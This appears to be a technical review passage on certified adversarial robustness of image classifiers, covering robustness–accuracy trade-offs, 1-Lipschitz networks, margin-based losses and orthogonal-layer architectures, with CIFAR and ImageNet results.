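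*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a mathematical argument for the trade-off. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, and each input has one strong feature that equals y 95% of the time and 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.03·y plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but averaging them cancels most of the noise and gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every value by 0.06 can turn each 0.03·y into −0.03·y, which makes the weak features point to the wrong class but hardly changes the strong feature.

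A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. Any classifier that does better on clean inputs has to rely on the weak features. With these numbers, their theorem limits the robust accuracy of a classifier with a clean error rate of δ to at most 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) splits a classifier's errors under attack into two parts. The natural error is the share of clean inputs it gets wrong. The boundary error is the share it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for a permitted perturbation to change the answer. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, with 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under PGD, had a natural error of 12.7% and a boundary error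 of at least 41.5%.

TRADES minimises the ordinary loss plus β times a term that measures how much the predicted probabilities change between an image and the worst perturbed version that a few steps of PGD can find. Raising β pushes the decision boundary away from the images but somewhat increases natural error. Splitting robust error into natural error and boundary error does not prove that the two conflict, because some classifier might have low error of both kinds.

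### Well-separated classes

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues depends on noise that mixes the two classes, so that no classifier can get every input right. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether classes of real images mix in this way. In four image datasets, the distance between images of different classes was far larger than the usual attack sizes. They concluded that there is a classifier with a small local Lipschitz constant around the data that is perfectly accurate even under attack. The local constant is the largest change in output per unit change in input within some neighbourhood, whereas the Lipschitz constant L covers all possible inputs.

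Like Huster and colleagues' 2018 argument for a global limit, this proves only that a good classifier exists. Liang and Huang (2020), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, went further and proved that, under the same kind of separation, a neural network can reach 100% robust accuracy. They didn't show how to find that network from a limited number of training images.

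On this view, the difficulty lies in learning rather than in the data. Prach and Lampert also argue, in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), that the hard part is learning robust classifiers that work on new images. According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five points of certified robust accuracy.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) also relies on more data, through a method called robust self-training. An ordinary classifier first labels extra unlabelled images. A second network then learns to predict those labels on both the clean images and perturbed copies. The method can be combined with TRADES.

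### Any boundary with a 1-Lipschitz network

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, asked whether a Lipschitz limit itself lowers clean accuracy. An ordinary network g has some Lipschitz constant L, usually unknown. The function g/L is 1-Lipschitz and classifies every input as g does, so it has the same clean accuracy and true robustness.

They also proved that a 1-Lipschitz function can produce any decision boundary, as long as each class forms a closed set. The signed distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, is such a function, because moving an input by a distance d changes its signed distance by at most d. Its certificates are the best possible, because each one equals the true distance to the boundary. A Lipschitz limit therefore restricts how steeply the scores change, but not the shape of the boundary.

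To illustrate this, they trained a small 1-Lipschitz network to reproduce the signed distance to a Koch snowflake, a nearly fractal outline. They then gave every CIFAR-100 training image a random label and trained a network with two orthogonal layers of 1,024 units and a normalised output layer. It memorised more than 99.8% of the labels. With one loss function, 91% of the training images had a certificate at an l2 radius of 36/255. The network classified only 1% of new images correctly, which is chance level. The Lipschitz limit evidently does not stop a network from fitting its training data, and large certificates on that data do not show that the network will classify new images correctly.

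### The temperature of the loss

If 1-Lipschitz networks can fit anything, their low accuracy needs another explanation. Béthune and colleagues blamed the loss function in part. For two classes with labels y = +1 and −1 and a score f(x) whose sign is the answer, the logistic loss is

log(1 + exp(−τ · y · f(x))).

The temperature τ multiplies the scores, and most software sets it to 1. An unconstrained network can make its scores larger by itself, so τ hardly matters. In a 1-Lipschitz network, τ scales the scores as the Lipschitz constant otherwise would.

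If two training points of opposite classes are at a distance of 1, the scores of a 1-Lipschitz function can differ by at most 1 between them, so the best it can do for both is 0.5 and −0.5. These scores classify both points correctly with a certified radius of 0.5 each, and no classifier could do better for both. But the loss at τ = 1 is log(1 + e^(−0.5)), or 0.47, not far below the 0.69 of a function that always outputs zero. At τ = 20, the loss for scores of 0.5 and −0.5 is 0.00005.

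A high loss on correct answers does no harm here, but it can when examples of different classes lie close together. Suppose nine examples of class +1 sit at one point, and one example of class −1 lies 0.2 away. At τ = 1 the loss is lowest when the score is about 2.2 at the nine and 2.0 at the one, so the one is misclassified. This happens because the loss on the nine keeps falling as their scores grow, long after they are correct. At τ = 20 the best scores are about 0.16 and −0.04, so all ten are correct but the certificates are tiny. Béthune and colleagues saw the same effect in classes made of a large and a small cluster, where networks trained at a low temperature treated the small clusters as noise.

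Their CIFAR-10 experiment shows the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. They trained the same convolutional network, without data augmentation, at six temperatures. The table gives clean accuracy, along with certified accuracy and accuracy under a PGD attack at l2 radii of 36/255 (about 0.14) and 108/255 (about 0.42), all in per cent.

| τ | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | PGD, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 | PGD, 108/255 |
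|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.8 | 30.8 | 52.5 | 2.0 | 38.8 |
| 4 | 62.1 | 42.9 | 56.8 | 13.1 | 44.3 |
| 2 | 56.8 | 44.6 | 53.5 | 23.1 | 45.7 |
| 1 | 51.0 | 43.3 | 48.2 | 29.3 | 40.4 |
| 0.5 | 45.0 | 39.8 | 43.4 | 30.4 | 36.9 |
| 0.25 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 39.5 | 29.7 | 35.1 |

Lowering τ from 2 to 0.5 raises certified accuracy at the larger radius from 23% to 30%, but lowers accuracy under PGD from 46% to 37%. True robust accuracy lies between the certified and PGD accuracies, so the lower temperature may have tightened the certificates without making the network more robust.

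Extra training data helped much more at high temperatures. At τ = 8, going from 2% of the training set to all of it raised clean accuracy from 37.8% to 62.8%. At τ = 0.25, accuracy rose only from 33.8% to 40.6%, which suggests underfitting.

With data augmentation and a well-tuned loss, a 1-Lipschitz network with only 0.4 million parameters reached 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, without residual sums, batch normalisation or dropout. The exactly orthogonal networks in the previous section reached 72% to 76%, and large unconstrained networks reach about 96%. The 88.2% was achieved with clean accuracy as the goal, so it is not comparable with certified figures from networks trained for robustness.

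At the other extreme, as τ approaches zero, the logistic loss turns into a loss that rewards only the average of y·f(x). The best function for it computes the Wasserstein distance between the two classes. This function has the highest average certificate, with misclassified points counting negatively, but it can classify poorly. Béthune and colleagues gave an example on a line, with 20 points of one class at 0, 4, 8 and so on, and 20 of the other at 3, 7, 11 and so on. The best function rises by 3 from each point of the first class to its neighbour in the second, and can fall by at most 1 before the next pair. It therefore climbs along the whole line, and no threshold classifies more than 21 of the 40 points correctly.

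Béthune and colleagues could move along this range on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, by changing τ during training. Two networks that started at τ = 1 and τ = 4 and ended at τ = 2 reached 77.5% and 77.2% accuracy, and gave the same answer on 93.5% of the validation images. They suggested that one run with a changing τ could replace a search over many fixed values. Wider networks had both higher accuracy and larger certificates, so the measured trade-off depends on network size and is not a fixed property of the images.

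### Offsets and margins

A loss can also demand a certificate of a particular size. Tsuzuku and colleagues did this in 2018 with Lipschitz-margin training, in which the user picks a target radius c:

1. Compute the scores for a training image and an estimate of the network's Lipschitz constant L.
2. Add √2·c·L to the score of every wrong class.
3. Compute the usual loss on the altered scores.

The correct class still has the highest score after step 2 only if the margin exceeds √2·c·L, which is the condition for a certificate at radius c. The method adds about as much computation as one more image in each batch. Tsuzuku and colleagues warned that a larger c does not always help, because when c is extremely large the best option is a constant function, which is perfectly stable but useless.

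Prach and Lampert combined such an offset with a temperature in their AOL networks. With s the vector of scores, their loss is

t · crossentropy(softmax((s − u·y)/t)),

where y is now a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, so u is subtracted from the correct score only. Their t divides the scores where Béthune's τ multiplies them, so a small t corresponds to a large τ. For a 1-Lipschitz network, an offset of u = √2 corresponds to a target radius of 1.

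With two classes, this loss pushes the margin M upwards with strength σ((u − M)/t), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. At the default settings, u = √2 and t = 1/4, the strength is 0.97 at a margin of 0.5, 0.5 at a margin of √2, and 0.09 at a margin of 2. Training therefore pushes strongly on each image until its certified radius approaches 1, and only weakly after that. Without the offset u, the strength at a margin of 0.5 would be only 0.12.

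Prach and Lampert varied u and t together on CIFAR-10, using their smallest network. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Target radius (u/√2) | t | Clean | CRA, 36/255 | CRA, 72/255 | CRA, 108/255 | CRA, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 1/64 | 79.8 | 45.3 | 16.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| 1/4 | 1/16 | 77.4 | 63.0 | 47.6 | 33.0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 70.4 | 62.6 | 55.0 | 47.9 | 22.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 59.8 | 55.5 | 50.9 | 46.5 | 30.8 |
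| 16 | 4 | 48.2 | 45.2 | 42.2 | 39.4 | 28.6 |

Raising the target radius from 1/4 to 1 reduced clean accuracy by 7 points and increased certified robust accuracy (CRA) at 108/255 by 15 points, but left CRA at 36/255 almost unchanged. Raising the target beyond 4 reduced both clean accuracy and CRA at every radius reported.

The largest AOL network showed the same trade-off. Its clean accuracy was about 5 points lower than that of the later SOC network (71.6% against 76.4%), but its CRA at 108/255 was 13.5 points higher (49.0% against 35.5%). Someone who cares only about small perturbations would prefer the SOC network, so which design looks better can depend on the radius used for the comparison.

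The sweep also gives a rough estimate of how much of the lost clean accuracy comes from the loss. The simple unconstrained network of Prach and Lampert reached 83.4%, 13 points above the AOL network at the default setting, though the two networks differ in structure. Changing only u and t recovered 9.4 of those points.

In 2021, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson built the margin into the classifier with GloRo. As Brau and colleagues describe it, GloRo adds an extra class that means "not certified", whose score is the runner-up's score plus an offset of √2·L·ε. The network has a certificate at radius ε exactly when this extra class does not have the highest score, so ordinary training with the extra class also trains for certificates. On CIFAR-10, GloRo reached 77.0% clean accuracy and 58.4% CRA at 36/255. Losses designed later for ImageNet vary the offset from image to image.

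### Large norms in robust networks

Liang and Huang doubted that weight norms were the right target. Weight norms matter for robustness only if large layer norms give a large Lipschitz constant, a large Lipschitz constant gives steep changes near the images, and steep changes let small perturbations change the answer. They argued that the first two conditions can fail.

A ReLU network can have very large layer norms and a Lipschitz constant of zero. For example, if the first layer computes h = ReLU(1000x) and the second computes ReLU(−1000h), the output is always zero because h is never negative. A network with a very large global Lipschitz constant can also be robust if its steep parts lie away from the data. Liang and Huang proved that a network with 100% robust accuracy can have an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant.

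Tsuzuku and colleagues had measured an ordinary network, where their bound on L was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find anywhere. Slopes close to individual images were nearly as steep as that maximum, so the looseness came almost entirely from the bound.

To test the effect of norms in practice, Liang and Huang trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10, limiting the norms in several ways. One was their own penalty, norm decay, which adds the average max norm of the layers (or its counterpart for columns) to the loss. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at an l∞ perturbation size of only 1/255, because every network scored about zero at 4/255 and 8/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy, in per cent.

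| Network | No limit | Weight decay 0.01 | Singular values clipped at 1 | Max-norm penalty 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 90.4 / 60.2 | 91.6 / 56.3 | 89.1 / 52.2 | 91.8 / 56.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 93.2 / 37.0 | 94.3 / 28.2 | 94.0 / 41.7 | 93.0 / 20.0 |
| SENet-18 | 93.1 / 35.7 | 94.2 / 23.5 | 94.2 / 35.6 | 93.0 / 28.6 |
| RegNetX | 91.8 / 34.8 | 93.6 / 23.7 | 93.4 / 28.8 | 93.4 / 23.2 |

The strongest weight decay raised clean accuracy by one or two points and lowered robust accuracy by 4 to 12 points. Clipping singular values at 1, the closest of these methods to orthogonality, improved robustness in one network, left it unchanged in another and reduced it in two. Liang and Huang suggested that limits on the norms make it harder for the network to be smooth around the images while also classifying them correctly, but they did not test this directly.

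They also trained the four networks adversarially with three methods, including TRADES. The max norms of the layers in these robust networks were similar to those in ordinary networks, or larger in the case of ResNet and SENet. The robustness evidently came from smoothness near the data, which the layer norms do not measure.

The findings are consistent with the weak results of Parseval training under strong attacks. They are weaker evidence about networks with a hard constraint, which Liang and Huang left out of the main comparison because such networks also differ in architecture. They did attack one BCOP network, and its accuracy under AutoAttack at an l∞ size of 8/255 was only 8.4%, against 59.5% for the best adversarially trained network of the time. But an l∞ perturbation of that size can have an l2 length of 1.74, more than 12 times the radius at which Li and colleagues had certified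 their network.

Liang and Huang also argued that a global limit harms accuracy, because no 1-Lipschitz function can fit 1/x between 0.5 and 1, where the slope reaches 4. This is true when the output must match a value, but a classifier can rescale its scores without changing its answers, as Béthune and colleagues pointed out. Liang and Huang's remaining objection is that small norms are unnecessary for robustness as measured by attacks. A certificate that takes little compute still needs small norms, because computing local Lipschitz constants exactly is impractical for large networks.

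Liang and Huang proposed training for local smoothness instead. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) does this by adding random noise to training images and penalising the network whenever its output changes by more than a set limit. The paper combines this training with a classifier that compares images with learned typical examples of each class. On MNIST, the combination kept about 52.9% accuracy under PGD with ε = 0.20, where the accuracy of the unconstrained networks collapsed. The method gives no robustness certificate, because random samples can miss places where the output changes sharply.

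### Comparison with adversarial training

Adversarial training remains far ahead in measured robustness, with 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against l∞ perturbations of size 8/255. For l2 perturbations, the closest comparison is between the largest AOL network, certified at a radius of 0.42, and the adversarially trained network that Trockman and Kolter cited, attacked at a radius of 0.5. The adversarially trained network is about 19 points more accurate on clean images and 24 points more accurate under perturbation. Part of the gap under perturbation arises because a certificate gives a lower bound on robustness and an attack gives an upper bound, but this does not explain the gap in clean accuracy.

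Adversarial training does not prove that a model is robust, however, and testing with attacks can badly overstate its robustness. Khan and colleagues recount that AutoAttack, when it appeared, gave lower robust accuracy than originally reported for 48 of 49 published defences. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 defences and 30 points for eight.

Training the 74% model also took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Brau and colleagues report a fitted scaling law under which this approach would reach at most about 90% robust accuracy and would need roughly 10³⁰ operations to get there, a billion times more. Generated images, which the 74% model relied on, have also raised the CRA of 1-Lipschitz networks by up to eight points.

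## Training and tuning on ImageNet, 2023 to 2026

The certified results described so far come from small images. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and classifiers usually read its photographs at 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 values per image. Hu, Zou and colleagues produced the first deterministic certificates for it in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023). Their network had 45.6% clean accuracy and 35.0% certified robust accuracy (CRA) at an l2 radius of 36/255. In January 2026, LipNeXt reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% CRA with about 2 billion parameters. The ordinary network in Jia's 2016 experiments had 78.4% clean accuracy, so the gap in clean accuracy has narrowed from 33 points to 21.

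A radius of 36/255 is a weaker test on ImageNet than on CIFAR, because a perturbation spread evenly over the image changes each value by only 0.09 of a brightness level, compared with 0.65 on CIFAR. A radius of 1 on ImageNet is closer to the CIFAR test, at 0.66 of a level per value, and accuracy at that radius is much lower.

### Why a thousand classes are harder

Hu and colleagues shuffled ImageNet's classes and trained networks on the first 100, the first 200 and so on up to all 1,000. Between 100 classes and 1,000, an ordinary network lost about 10 points of accuracy, while networks trained for certificates at radius 1 lost about 30 points in both clean accuracy and CRA. To certify a radius ε, a network must keep images with different labels at least 2ε apart, and each added class adds boundaries that must be kept away from the images. ImageNet also contains mislabelled photographs and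 photographs of several objects, for which a large margin around one label makes little sense.

Overfitting can be a problem as well as underfitting. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, Hu and colleagues found that their networks overfitted easily, so they added stronger data augmentation.

In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) show theoretically that a network's average margin loss on its training images is unlikely to fall far below its error rate on new images. How large the gap can be depends on how well networks of that kind can match random signs, which a small Lipschitz constant or a large training set limits. They conclude that training cannot enlarge every margin indefinitely, especially on large datasets.

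The theorem does not imply that the error rate must be high, and its numbers give little guidance. When the Lipschitz constant and target margin are both 1, its upper bound on the ability to match random signs equals the average Euclidean length of an image. That is close to 30 for CIFAR-10 images with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, although the true quantity cannot exceed one half.

### Compute and settings that do not transfer

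Training on ImageNet takes too long for the sweeps that researchers do on CIFAR. Hu and colleagues trained their network, LiResNet, for 400 epochs on eight GPUs. On a newer machine with eight H100s, each epoch takes 5.3 minutes, so a full run takes 35 hours. A sweep like that of Achour and colleagues, with ten runs for each of seven penalty weights, would take 103 days on that machine.

Researchers therefore choose most settings on smaller datasets and change a few for ImageNet. The table shows what Lai and colleagues changed for BRONet, a network with orthogonal convolutions.

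| Setting | CIFAR | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Training length | 800 epochs | 400 epochs |
| Images per batch | 256 | 1,024 |
| Weight decay | 0.00004 | None |
| Radius that the loss asks for | 108/255 | 72/255 |
| Step that shrinks the feature map | Learned convolution | Fixed l2 pooling |
| Layers with a penalty on the norm instead of orthogonal weights | First layer only | First layer and six more |

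Weight decay was removed because it lowered accuracy on ImageNet. Lai and colleagues chose the three settings of their new loss function on a small test network, then reused them on ImageNet.

None of these ImageNet results involve Parseval regularisation. Cisse and colleagues tested it only on small images, and it lowered clean accuracy in Lassance's trial on ImageNet32×32, a version of ImageNet with shrunken images. The ImageNet comparisons by Hu, Lai and their colleagues include no Parseval network. The closest full-size experiments used the orthogonality penalties of 2018 and 2019, which gave no certificates.

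### LiResNet and the EMMA loss

LiResNet is a residual network with a tighter Lipschitz bound. For an ordinary residual block x + g(x), the usual bound is 1 plus the Lipschitz constant of g. This is exact only if the input that g stretches the most has the same direction as g's output, which is unlikely in high dimensions. Suppose g is linear and preserves length, and its output is always perpendicular to its input. The block then stretches every vector by √2, but the bound is 2. Over 12 blocks, the true factor is at most 64, while the bound is 4,096.

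Hu and colleagues replaced g with a single convolution. The block x + Conv(x) is then also a convolution, with 1 added to the central weight that connects each channel to itself, so power iteration can estimate the norm of the whole block. They placed the activations between the blocks.

LiResNet uses the GloRo method, which puts the product of the layers' norms into the loss. Training therefore limits the Lipschitz constant of the whole network without fixing any single layer's norm or forcing the weights to be orthogonal. This limit is soft, like the Parseval penalty. Unlike a Parseval network, LiResNet computes the resulting constant and so can certify its predictions.

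The design made greater depth useful. On CIFAR-10 with 256 channels, the CRA of plain convolutional networks fell from 64.0% with 6 blocks to 59.2% with 12, and networks with 18 blocks did not converge. Networks with ordinary residual blocks stayed near 60% at all three depths. LiResNet's CRA rose from 65.5% with 6 blocks to 66.6% with 18, but levelled off at 66.9% with 30 or more. Widening a 12-block network from 64 channels to 512, which multiplies the number of weights in its blocks by 64, raised CRA only from 64.6% to 66.9%.

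The other change was the loss. GloRo's extra class depends only on the closest wrong class, so training pushes away one rival at a time. With many classes, the closest rival keeps changing. In the first 100 epochs on Tiny-ImageNet it differed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of images, against about 10% on CIFAR-10. Hu and colleagues' replacement, Efficient Margin Maximisation (EMMA), works on all the wrong classes at once:

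1. For each wrong class i, compute the radius already certified against it, (f_y − f_i)/K_i, where f_y is the score of the correct class, f_i that of class i, and K_i the Lipschitz constant of the gap between them.
2. Clip that radius to lie between 0 and the target ε.
3. Add K_i times the clipped radius to f_i, treating the added amount as a constant when computing gradients.
4. Apply the usual loss to the altered scores.

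For example, let every K_i be 1, the target radius 0.3, the correct score 2.0 and three wrong scores 2.1, 1.9 and 1.0. The certified radii are −0.1, 0.1 and 1.0, which become 0, 0.1 and 0.3 after clipping. The altered wrong scores are 2.1, 2.0 and 1.3, whereas a fixed allowance of 0.3 would give 2.4, 2.2 and 1.3. EMMA never raises a wrong score above the correct score, and it leaves a wrong score unchanged if it is already higher, so training first gets the answer right and then enlarges the radius.

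The fixed allowance constrained the network more. Hu and colleagues had to weaken data augmentation or lower the target radius to avoid underfitting, but this led to overfitting and worse results overall. They also increased the target radius during training, from a tenth of the test radius at the start to twice the test radius halfway through.

EMMA's advantage over an earlier GloRo loss grew with the number of classes. EMMA raised LiResNet's CRA by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and 1.2 to 1.5 on Tiny-ImageNet, but lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.2 on Tiny-ImageNet.

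The exactly orthogonal convolutions of the time did not easily fit into memory with 224 × 224 images, and the GloRo penalty also performed better in Hu and colleagues' tests. Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images took less than a minute. The main rival, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. It has certified more ImageNet images at the same radius, but it needs about 100,000 runs of the network per image, and its certificates can be wrong about 0.1% of the time.

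### Orthogonal layers in BRONet

Orthogonal weights returned to these networks gradually. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023), a follow-up to LiResNet, kept the penalised convolutions but added fully connected layers with orthogonal weights. These performed better than fully connected layers with a penalty, which need more training steps to become nearly orthogonal. Increasing the number of orthogonal layers from eight to 16 brought little further improvement.

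Lai and colleagues then made most of the convolutions orthogonal as well. Their block reflector layer builds its weights from an unconstrained matrix V with more rows than columns:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

This matrix reverses every vector in the space spanned by V's columns and leaves every perpendicular vector unchanged, so it preserves length. If V is the single column (1, 1), W has rows (0, −1) and (−1, 0), so it sends (1, 1) to (−1, −1) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. For convolutions, the layer applies the formula at each spatial frequency, as the Cayley layer does.

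The only matrix to invert is VᵀV, which is small when V has few columns. V must also be narrow because a square V always gives W = −I. Lai and colleagues used between an eighth and a half as many columns as channels. A single layer of this kind can produce only symmetric orthogonal matrices, which rules out most rotations, but in deep networks it performed no worse than more general layers.

BRONet also has a new loss, logit annealing, which builds on the offset and temperature of Prach and Lampert:

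loss = −T(1 − p)^β log p,

where p is the probability of the correct class after subtracting an offset ξ from its score and dividing all scores by T. Lai and colleagues used T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5. With two classes, the factor (1 − p)^β is 0.71 at a margin of 0, 0.31 at a margin of 1 and 0.03 at a margin of 2. The loss thus nearly vanishes for images with large margins, which leaves the network's limited capacity for the others. On CIFAR-100 it raised the median certified radius from 0.258 with the ordinary loss to 0.284.

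On ImageNet, Lai and colleagues added their changes to LiResNet one at a time. The CRA figures are for a radius of 36/255.

| Network | Clean (%) | CRA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, trained again by Lai and colleagues | 47.3 | 35.3 |
| With logit annealing | 47.8 | 36.6 |
| With fixed pooling as well | 48.8 | 37.1 |
| With orthogonal convolutions as well (BRONet) | 49.3 | 37.6 |

Orthogonal convolutions added half a point to each figure, and about a point of CRA at larger radii. Retraining LiResNet had already raised its clean accuracy 1.7 points above the published result, so the choice between a penalty and exact orthogonality matters less here than the rest of the training procedure. BRONet kept the penalty in its first seven convolutions on ImageNet because Lai and colleagues found that the early layers benefit from more freedom.

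### LipNeXt's optimiser

Hu and colleagues (Kai Hu led both the LiResNet and the LipNeXt work) went back to optimisation on the orthogonal manifold. LipNeXt stores its orthogonal matrices directly and updates them with a manifold version of Adam, a standard optimiser that scales each entry's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. With X the current square matrix and G the gradient of the loss, the optimiser works as follows:

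1. Take S, the skew-symmetric part of XᵀG, which corresponds to a pure rotation of X.
2. Update m, a running average of S, and v, a running average of the squares of its entries. Set Δ = −η·m/√v, dividing entry by entry, with a learning rate η of about 0.001.
3. Replace X with X·exp(Δ), using a short approximation of the exponential.
4. Every K steps, return to the weights of K steps ago and apply half of the total update since then.
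5. At the end of each epoch, decompose X as UΣVᵀ and replace it with UVᵀ, the nearest orthogonal matrix.

The paper's pseudocode omits the multiplication by Xᵀ in step 1 and the square root in step 2, but its other formulas include both. Without Xᵀ, the exponential would not in general be orthogonal.

Step 3 saves most of the computation. For a small Δ, the first few terms of the exponential's series are enough. LipNeXt sets the number of terms from the Frobenius norm of Δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The last column gives the largest error, derived from the series, that one step can cause in a singular value of X.

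| Frobenius norm of Δ | Approximation | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | I + Δ + Δ²/2 | 0.0000002 |
| 0.05 to 0.25 | Also Δ³/6 | 0.00004 |
| 0.25 to 1 | Also Δ⁴/24 | 0.0008 |
| 1 or more | Full exponential | Rounding only |

The extra work is at most five matrix multiplications per update. Singla and Feizi's skew orthogonal convolutions also truncate the series, but they need more terms because they exponentiate the whole parameter, which does not shrink with the learning rate.

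The size of Δ depends on the network's width as well as the learning rate. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with every entry equal to 0.001 has a Frobenius norm of 4.1, large enough to require the full exponential. Averaging over recent gradients makes most entries smaller than 0.001. Hu and colleagues chose the thresholds empirically and do not report how often each case occurs.

Step 4 adapts Lookahead, an existing technique that replaces the weights every K steps with the average of the current weights and those from K steps earlier. The average of two orthogonal matrices is generally not orthogonal. For example, averaging the identity and a rotation by 90° gives a matrix that shrinks every vector to 71% of its length. LipNeXt instead halves the accumulated rotation, which here gives a rotation by 45°. For larger matrices, adding up the updates gives only an approximation of the accumulated rotation,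 because the result of combining rotations in more than two dimensions generally depends on their order.

The projection in step 5 removes the small errors that build up from the truncated series. It needs a slow singular value decomposition, but only once per epoch. Leaving out the projection lowered CRA by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 on CIFAR-100, and leaving out the averaging had about the same effect.

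An ImageNet epoch took 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt with a billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for BRONet with 86 million. The full matrix exponential and repeated QR decompositions made manifold steps unattractive in 2017, but this objection has largely gone.

### Shifts instead of convolutions

A manifold optimiser operates on a matrix, but Brau and colleagues know of no retraction that acts directly on a convolution's weights and keeps the convolution 1-Lipschitz. In 2023 Hu and colleagues tested transformers whose attention was modified to have a finite Lipschitz constant, but these reached 56.6% CRA on CIFAR-10, about ten points below LiResNet.

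LipNeXt mixes information between positions by shifting channels, because a length-preserving convolution of a single channel can do little more than shift it. The shifts, which have no learned weights, move a sixteenth of the channels one position in each of four directions (up, down, left and right) and leave the other three quarters in place.

One block applies these operations to an array X with C channels at each position:

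1. Add a learned number to each position, the same for all channels, so that the network can tell positions apart.
2. Multiply the channels at each position by an orthogonal C × C matrix R.
3. Shift some of the channels.
4. Multiply by Rᵀ, which undoes step 2 except for what the shift has moved.
5. Multiply by a second orthogonal matrix M and add a bias.
6. Replace the first three quarters of the channels with their absolute values.

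R lets each block shift different combinations of features. Without the shift, steps 2 and 4 would cancel. Adding the same numbers to two inputs leaves their difference unchanged, and taking absolute values never enlarges a difference, so the block is 1-Lipschitz. At the end, the network reduces each channel to the square root of the sum of its squared values over all positions.

On CIFAR-10, a network with no shifted channels had 62.2% clean accuracy, one with every channel shifted had 79.0%, and one with a quarter of them shifted had 85.0%. Hu and colleagues suspect that shifting every channel destroys information about position. Changing the activation or the handling of image edges changed clean accuracy by less than one percentage point.

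### What each family needs tuned

| Family | Main settings | Reported sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality penalty | Weight of the penalty, its schedule, strength of weight decay | The useful weight fell tenfold or more between CIFAR and larger images |
| Penalty on the network's constant (LiResNet) | Target radius and its schedule, loss function | A fixed allowance led to underfitting or overfitting |
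| Orthogonal parameterisation (BRONet) | Layer type, width of V, loss settings, initial weights | Layer types differed by about two points in the same network |
| Manifold optimiser (LipNeXt) | Learning rate, series thresholds, averaging interval, target radius, share of shifted channels | The share of shifted channels changed accuracy by 6 points or more, other tested choices by about 1 |

Lai and colleagues put seven kinds of layer into the LiResNet design and trained each network with extra generated images. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy ranged from 85.4% to 87.2% and certified robust accuracy (CRA) from 76.4% to 78.3%. Three kinds of layer needed so much memory that their networks had only two or six convolutional layers instead of 12. LOT, which computes the polar factor by an iterative method, lost its orthogonality when Lai and colleagues used a common random initialisation instead of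 the identity.

Exact methods have no penalty weight to tune, so they avoid the problem that affected Parseval training on ImageNet32×32. The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy remains, and the target radius of the loss now controls it. LipNeXt's published tests do not vary the learning rate or the averaging interval, so how much these settings matter on ImageNet is unknown.

### Low precision and faulty code

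Researchers usually train large models with bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that takes half the memory of 32-bit numbers. LiResNet occasionally overflowed in this format on ImageNet, so Hu and colleagues trained it with 32-bit numbers. BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers, which take 64 bits each. LipNeXt uses only matrix multiplications, shifts and simple activations, and it trained stably with bfloat16.

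The certificates can be inexact even when training is stable. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.06 apart, while a certificate at a radius of 36/255 needs a margin of only 0.2 between two scores. Brau and colleagues warn that LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole training pipeline. Projecting the final weights and running the certifier in higher precision would avoid most of the problem.

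Programming errors can do more damage than rounding errors. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library that collects orthogonal and 1-Lipschitz layers from many separate code releases and tests them. Testing showed that a published activation lacked a factor of 1/√2, so it could enlarge a change in its input √2-fold. Ten such layers could enlarge a change 32-fold, in a network whose certificates assume a Lipschitz constant of 1. The library's tests accept errors of 0.01% to 0.5% in the singular values, depending on the method. At 0.5%, 32 layers could together exceed a Lipschitz constant of 1 by 17%.

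The library also weakens the argument that orthogonal convolutions take too much compute. Its default layer builds the orthogonal filter once and then runs an ordinary convolution. On ImageNet with batches of 256, this takes at most 1.13 times as long as an unconstrained convolution. Boissin and colleagues note that training for certificates still tends to need more epochs.

### The effect of model size

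The table gives ImageNet results at a radius of 36/255. LiResNet++ is the network from *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images in training | Clean (%) | CRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 86 million | No | 45.6 | 35.0 |
| LiResNet++ | 83 million | Yes | 49.0 | 38.3 |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3 | 40.7 |
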